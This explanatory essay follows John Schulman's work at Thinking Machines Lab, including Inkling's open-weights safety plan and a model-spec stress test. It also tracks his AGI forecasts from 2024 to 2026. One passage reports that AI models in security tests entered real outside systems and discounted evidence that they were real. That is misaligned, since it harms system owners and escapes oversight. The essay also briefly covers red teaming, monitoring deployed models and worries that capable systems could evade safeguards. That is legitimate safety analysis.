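Inkling 2 Small was at first available only through Tinker. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. It is unclear whether it met that date. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a listing for the smaller model, lists only the Tinker launch for Inkling 2 Small and presents the Mini as the downloadable model.

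Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its first model, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, noted that the documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and that the part on training data contained "almost nothing of interest". Such sparse documentation is a weakness for a company that wants to spread knowledge of how to train AI, although its research articles are much more informative.

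### Testing model specifications

Schulman also continued to work on alignment, at least as a coauthor. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions and gaps in documents like the Model Spec, which Schulman had helped start at OpenAI. Schulman was the fourth of five authors and listed Thinking Machines Lab as his affiliation. Two of the others were at Anthropic, one was in its fellows programme and one was at Constellation, a research organisation. The work may have started while Schulman was at Anthropic, but some of it must have come later, because the tests included Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

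The method had four steps:

1. Take a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, draw 150,000 random pairs, and have AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
2. Write further versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.
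3. Collect answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. Have Claude 4 Opus score each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever of the two values gives the larger figure.

More than 70,000 of these roughly 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement pointed to faults in the Model Spec. Three AI judges read the document and decided by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models failed on 1.1% of requests. When OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, all five failed on 5.1%.

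This is suggestive because varied answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. If every answer fails, the rules may conflict. For example, under the Spec, models should assume users have good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous information, and some research requests make it hard to do both.

However, difficult requests could also cause disagreement and failure even if the document had no faults, and the models may not have learned the rules well. The judges were not very consistent either, with Claude 4 Sonnet flagging 48.1% of answers as non-compliant or ambiguous and OpenAI's o3 flagging 35.5%. Zhang and colleagues treated these differences as further evidence that the wording was unclear, and some of their examples support this. In one, the judges disagreed about whether a home-school science course that left out evolution broke a rule on factual accuracy.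 The method is therefore good for finding passages that need attention, but the percentages do not measure how much of the Spec is faulty.

### Who should shape AI?

Thinking Machines Lab gives the fullest account of its aims in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement from July 2026. The company says its mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment". It published the statement under its own name, so the text does not show which parts reflect Schulman's personal views.

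The argument starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. A shopkeeper knows things about customers and stock that are hard to write down and soon out of date. The company thinks a central AI, however intelligent, would have the same trouble gathering such knowledge as a central planner would. So it wants organisations to train models on what they know and to keep training them as that changes.

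The company makes a similar case about values. A few labs now decide how most AI behaves, which gives anyone who takes control of a lab a great deal of power. As a remedy, the company argues that people should be able to change a model's weights, because prompts change its surface behaviour but leave its deeper habits alone. It adds that a model whose core behaviour did change with a prompt would be easy to attack.

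The statement also criticises reliance on a "single alignment spec", a departure from Schulman's earlier work on OpenAI's Model Spec. The two approaches overlap, since the Model Spec lets users and developers adjust much of a model's behaviour, though within limits OpenAI sets. Thinking Machines Lab also trained Inkling to an internal specification, but people who download the weights can train the model to behave differently.

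That freedom is also the most obvious problem with the plan, because someone planning a cyberattack can train away a model's refusals. The company concedes that the power to shape a model deeply can also be used "for ill". Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published later in 2026, gives a fuller reply and proposes widening access in stages. A model might first go to a limited group through an interface the company monitors, then to the public, and only later become available to download. Tinker provides a stage in between, since customers can retrain a model while the company watches for misuse and can withdraw access, which nobody can do once the weights are released.

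The company tested the first Inkling models itself and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, to see what a malicious user could get out of them. These versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offer. That is a reasonable case for releasing Inkling, but it depends on Inkling being behind the frontier. The company accepts that the balance will change as its models improve, and it has not yet decided what evidence would stop a release. It hopes that leaving dangerous material out of pre-training will help, but acknowledges that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge itself.

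Schulman told Patel in 2024 that he was worried about competition. If AI can do a job alone, a firm that keeps people involved may be slower and more expensive than one that does not. Thinking Machines agrees that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is easy to state and no knowledge is hidden. It thinks most other work is different, and is developing models that people can interrupt and correct by voice or video as they work.

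This reply is plausible for now but incomplete. An AI system that spent months working in a shop could learn much of what the shopkeeper knows. The company offers no measurements showing that people and AI together will keep outperforming AI alone, and says each organisation will have to judge this for itself. Its own models are also becoming more autonomous. The company trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks and advertised its improvement in "long-horizon autonomous work".

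## What did Schulman predict about AGI, and how do the predictions stand?

Schulman's best-known forecasts come from his interview with Patel, published on 15 May 2024. He said, with very different degrees of confidence, that models would carry out whole coding projects within a year or two, that AGI could conceivably come in two or three years, and that AI might replace him in his job in about five years.

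### The forecasts of May 2024

Schulman was most confident about coding. He told Patel that within one or two years a model might take high-level instructions for a project, write the files, test the program, look at the output and perhaps revise the code. At the time, models mostly suggested single functions, and Patel thought they could work coherently for about five minutes.

Schulman's reason was that developers had barely tried training models on long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps. Most training data taught one step at a time, so he expected easy gains. Patel asked whether each advance, from an hour's work to a week's and then a month's, would need ten times the compute. Schulman doubted the pattern would be so regular. He argued that people seem to use the same mental machinery to plan a month ahead and ten years ahead, so a model that reached a certain level might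 suddenly handle much longer tasks.

In a follow-up question, Patel asked why models wouldn't be as good as a human colleague by the following year if coherence was the main thing missing. Schulman expected other weaknesses, such as poor research taste and trouble with ambiguity, but he could not say exactly which would hold models back. Patel concluded that OpenAI should plan for the possibility of AGI very soon, and Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable. Patel then described a scenario in which AGI arrived the next year. Schulman said he did not think AGI would come that soon, but that it "could be two or three years instead".

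Schulman was describing a possibility, partly to keep a hypothetical discussion going. Neither man defined AGI, and Schulman gave no probability. Patel put "plan for 2027 AGI" in the episode's title and headed the relevant chapter "Plan for AGI 2025", but Schulman named neither year. Adding three years to 2024 gives 2027, while 2025 was the date in Patel's scenario, which Schulman had just said he did not expect. Anyone who saw only the title could easily think an OpenAI cofounder had forecast AGI for 2027.

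Patel's last question asked for Schulman's median timeline for AI replacing his job. Schulman said "Maybe five years", which would mean an even chance by May 2029. He answered quickly, gave no reasons, and did not say whether he meant that AI would be able to do the job or that a company would give it the job.

### The plan for early AGI

Schulman wanted OpenAI to slow down if AGI came much sooner than expected. The company might delay training an even smarter model, or train it only in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and limit how widely it deployed the model it already had.

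Patel objected that if AGI turned out to be easy to build, other companies would soon have it too. Schulman agreed that developers racing to stay ahead might compromise on safety, and said the large ones would have to coordinate on limits to training or deployment. He thought this was possible because few organisations had the money and skills to train the largest models.

Schulman said he did not "have a good answer" to what companies would be waiting for during a pause. He thought a coordinated pause would leave the world in an okay position, but he did not know how companies could sustain it for long. When Patel pressed him, he said they could deploy once they had solved the technical problems of alignment well enough. That answer gives developers no way to judge when they have done so.

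Schulman hoped to avoid a long pause followed by a sudden release. He preferred frequent small releases, each slightly more capable than the last and with safety improved to match, so that developers could slow down if something looked scary. In case of a bigger jump, he suggested several protections:

- evaluations throughout training, to look for misbehaviour and for sudden gains in ability
- simulated deployments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), in conditions more likely to cause failure than real use
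- close monitoring after release, perhaps by another system that watches the deployed AIs

He also wanted the model itself to be well behaved and very hard to misuse, so safety would not depend on any one measure. These are sensible precautions, but the preference for small releases assumes developers can keep the steps small, and they may not know how large a step is until they have trained the next model.

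Patel also doubted that people could stay in charge after deployment, given competition between firms and between countries. Schulman replied that governments might have to require companies to keep people in the loop. Patel asked how anyone would monitor every firm, and what would happen if China refused. Schulman accepted that either every country or every model provider would have to agree, and that this would be difficult.

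Schulman's better answer for the near term was to make people liable for the damage AI-run firms cause. These firms might do well most of the time but occasionally fail badly in unusual situations, so liability could give them a reason to keep human oversight. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. Schulman conceded that if AI systems were one day better at everything, completely benevolent and more accountable than people, it might be fine to let them run firms.

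Coordination was still a problem in 2026. Two technical leaders at Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Nicholas Marwell, argued that any real slowdown would have to be global and verifiable, and that the United States could not accept slowing down while China continued. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 published their comments in *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). Schulman had also said that a pause needed coordination, but he had talked mainly about coordination among companies, which is easier to reach than an agreement between rival governments.

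Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reviewed the interview after Schulman's appointment. He was pleasantly surprised that Schulman was willing to admit what he did not know, and thought him the best person OpenAI could realistically have chosen. Mowshowitz had never heard a good plan for what to do if several companies reached AGI early either. But he found Schulman's proposed reactions much too mild, and expected a clever enough system to get around the layers of safeguards.

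Mowshowitz also thought Schulman had not grasped what it would mean for an AI to do his job. This is a serious criticism because an AI that could do Schulman's research could help build its successors, and the small steps in his plan might then come in very quick succession. However, Schulman gave the interview as head of post-training, before he was responsible for alignment, and Mowshowitz took that into account.

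### Why RLHF felt safe

Schulman told Patel that RLHF felt "very safe", even with very smart models, because the only goal of a model trained this way is to write a message that people will approve of.

He thought long tasks with tools might be different. A model rewarded for the final result might do "a lot of wacky things" that would make no sense to a person along the way. Still, he was sceptical about instrumental convergence, the idea that a system has reason to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He found it hard to imagine why a model would want to take over the world before writing a simple web app. He worried more about open-ended instructions such as "make money".

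In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of security tests in which its models had entered real outside systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. This supports Schulman's concern about tools and suggests that even a fairly specific task can lead a model with no wider ambition to behave harmfully.

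### The September 2026 panel

The other two researchers on Patel's September 2026 panel were Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, which provides a platform for training models. The three discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The panel ended with quick forecasts, which 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), reported in Chinese:

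- **A general remote worker, able to carry out a complex month-long project with other people.** Schulman expected a usable version in about a year, good at some things and less good at others. O'Neill also said about a year if the work had good software interfaces, but two if the AI had to use a browser. Millidge said three, because real jobs contain so many odd small tasks.
- **AI researchers becoming ten times as productive.** Schulman said two years, and Millidge agreed. O'Neill said five to ten, because his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment was the real bottleneck.
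- **AI better than top human experts at all cognitive work that can be done on a computer.** Schulman said three to four years, Millidge about five, and O'Neill five to ten. Millidge added that progress would take longer in specialised areas where nobody had bothered to spend the computing power.

According to the article's opening, all three agree that a tenfold gain within two years is quite credible, but O'Neill's answer later in the article contradicts this. Like the 2024 episode title, the opening makes a bolder claim than the speakers did.

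O'Neill's objection to the tenfold forecast can be put in numbers. If AI takes over a share p of a researcher's work and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which Patel had applied to firms in the 2024 interview. If AI does 80% of the work instantly, the remaining 20% still takes as long as before, so the researcher is only five times as productive. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, and more if AI's part takes any time. Reading results and choosing experiments could easily take up the remaining 10%.

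Schulman told Patel that even a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because it has poor judgement and cannot check its own work well enough. He described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, some declare it AGI, and after about a month it starts to feel dumb. He found it hard to predict how many times this would repeat.

The other panellists gave different reasons why progress might stall. Millidge suggested that AI might master every benchmark but still struggle in the real world, although he thought this unlikely. O'Neill wondered whether today's approach, a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained with RL, was too far from the best possible learner. He said the seemingly smooth progress of Moore's law depended on many separate inventions, and that current AI might not be able to make the next invention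 AI needs.

Schulman's experience shows why such breakthroughs are hard to forecast. He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, people suspected that predicting the next token would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the loss that noise would drown them out, but the approach worked. He said the most important advances tend to come from kinds of generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect.

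Continual learning is another obstacle. In 2024 Schulman had said that models lacked something between a single large training run and the temporary memory of their context. Two years later O'Neill reported that after hundreds of small updates by supervised fine-tuning, models begin to lose their earlier general abilities. RL changes the weights much less and so preserves those abilities better, but it also adds little new knowledge, which fits the argument in *LoRA Without Regret* that a single reward carries little information. The panel expected developers to work around this by retraining more often, moving from a new model every three months to one every week, day or even hour.

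Schulman thought that deciding what we want would be the last part of the work left to people, even if AI did everything technical. He said post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. His view is close to his company's July 2026 statement that AI should extend human will. It is also compatible with his forecast for expert-level AI, since people could still choose the goals for a system that was better than anyone at carrying them out. Millidge was less sure that choosing goals and carrying them out would stay separate. He said that to improve itself without people, AI would have to propose goals, pursue them, judge the results and set new ones for a long time without going off course.

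### The forecasts in December 2026

| Forecast | What Schulman meant | Date implied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole coding projects (2024) | A model writes, tests and revises code from high-level instructions | May 2025 to May 2026 | Correct, at least for projects of a few days |
| AGI in "two or three years" (2024) | A possibility raised in a hypothetical, with AGI undefined | May 2026 to May 2027 | Cannot be scored without a definition |
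| AI replaces Schulman's job (2024) | A median estimate | About May 2029 | Open |
| General remote worker (2026) | Usable but uneven | About September 2027 | Open |
| Tenfold researcher productivity (2026) | People get ten times as much research done with AI | About September 2028 | Open |
| Better than top experts (2026) | All cognitive work possible on a computer | September 2029 to September 2030 | Open |

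The coding forecast has held up well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". The second remark came about 19 months after Schulman's interview. By autumn 2026, according to 虎嗅网, Douglas was comparing Anthropic's models to a junior team member who could do one or two days' work alone. Eighteen months earlier, he had been writing his code line by line.

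OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The companies are describing their own products, but their reports agree with each other and with Karpathy's change of mind. The reports do not show that AI can run a project lasting months, and Schulman's remote-worker forecast suggests that he did not think it could yet.

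Schulman did not define AGI in the interview, so his "two or three years" remark cannot be judged right or wrong. By the loose definition he gave Manke, AGI has not arrived, and in September he forecast that something similar was at least three years away.

Some early evidence on research productivity comes from OpenAI, which found its researchers writing code faster and running more experiments. It expected overall progress to rise by less than those measures, and people still set the priorities. In a follow-up report in November, OpenAI described the agents' performance as still uneven. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, six months before Schulman's date for the tenfold gain.

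Schulman's estimates of when AI will replace him at his job and when it will reach expert level both come to about 2029 or 2030. The second target is much harder because it covers all computer-based work, not just his own. The similar dates therefore suggest that he came to expect somewhat faster AI progress between 2024 and 2026, though two quick answers are weak evidence. AI could also outperform Schulman before it replaced him, particularly if companies still wanted people to decide what models should do.

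Schulman's forecast was no longer unusual by the end of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He had been watching AI's progress in fields with checkable answers. He also cited METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

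Others still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two forecasters how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance above 50%. Ege Erdil put it at around 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.
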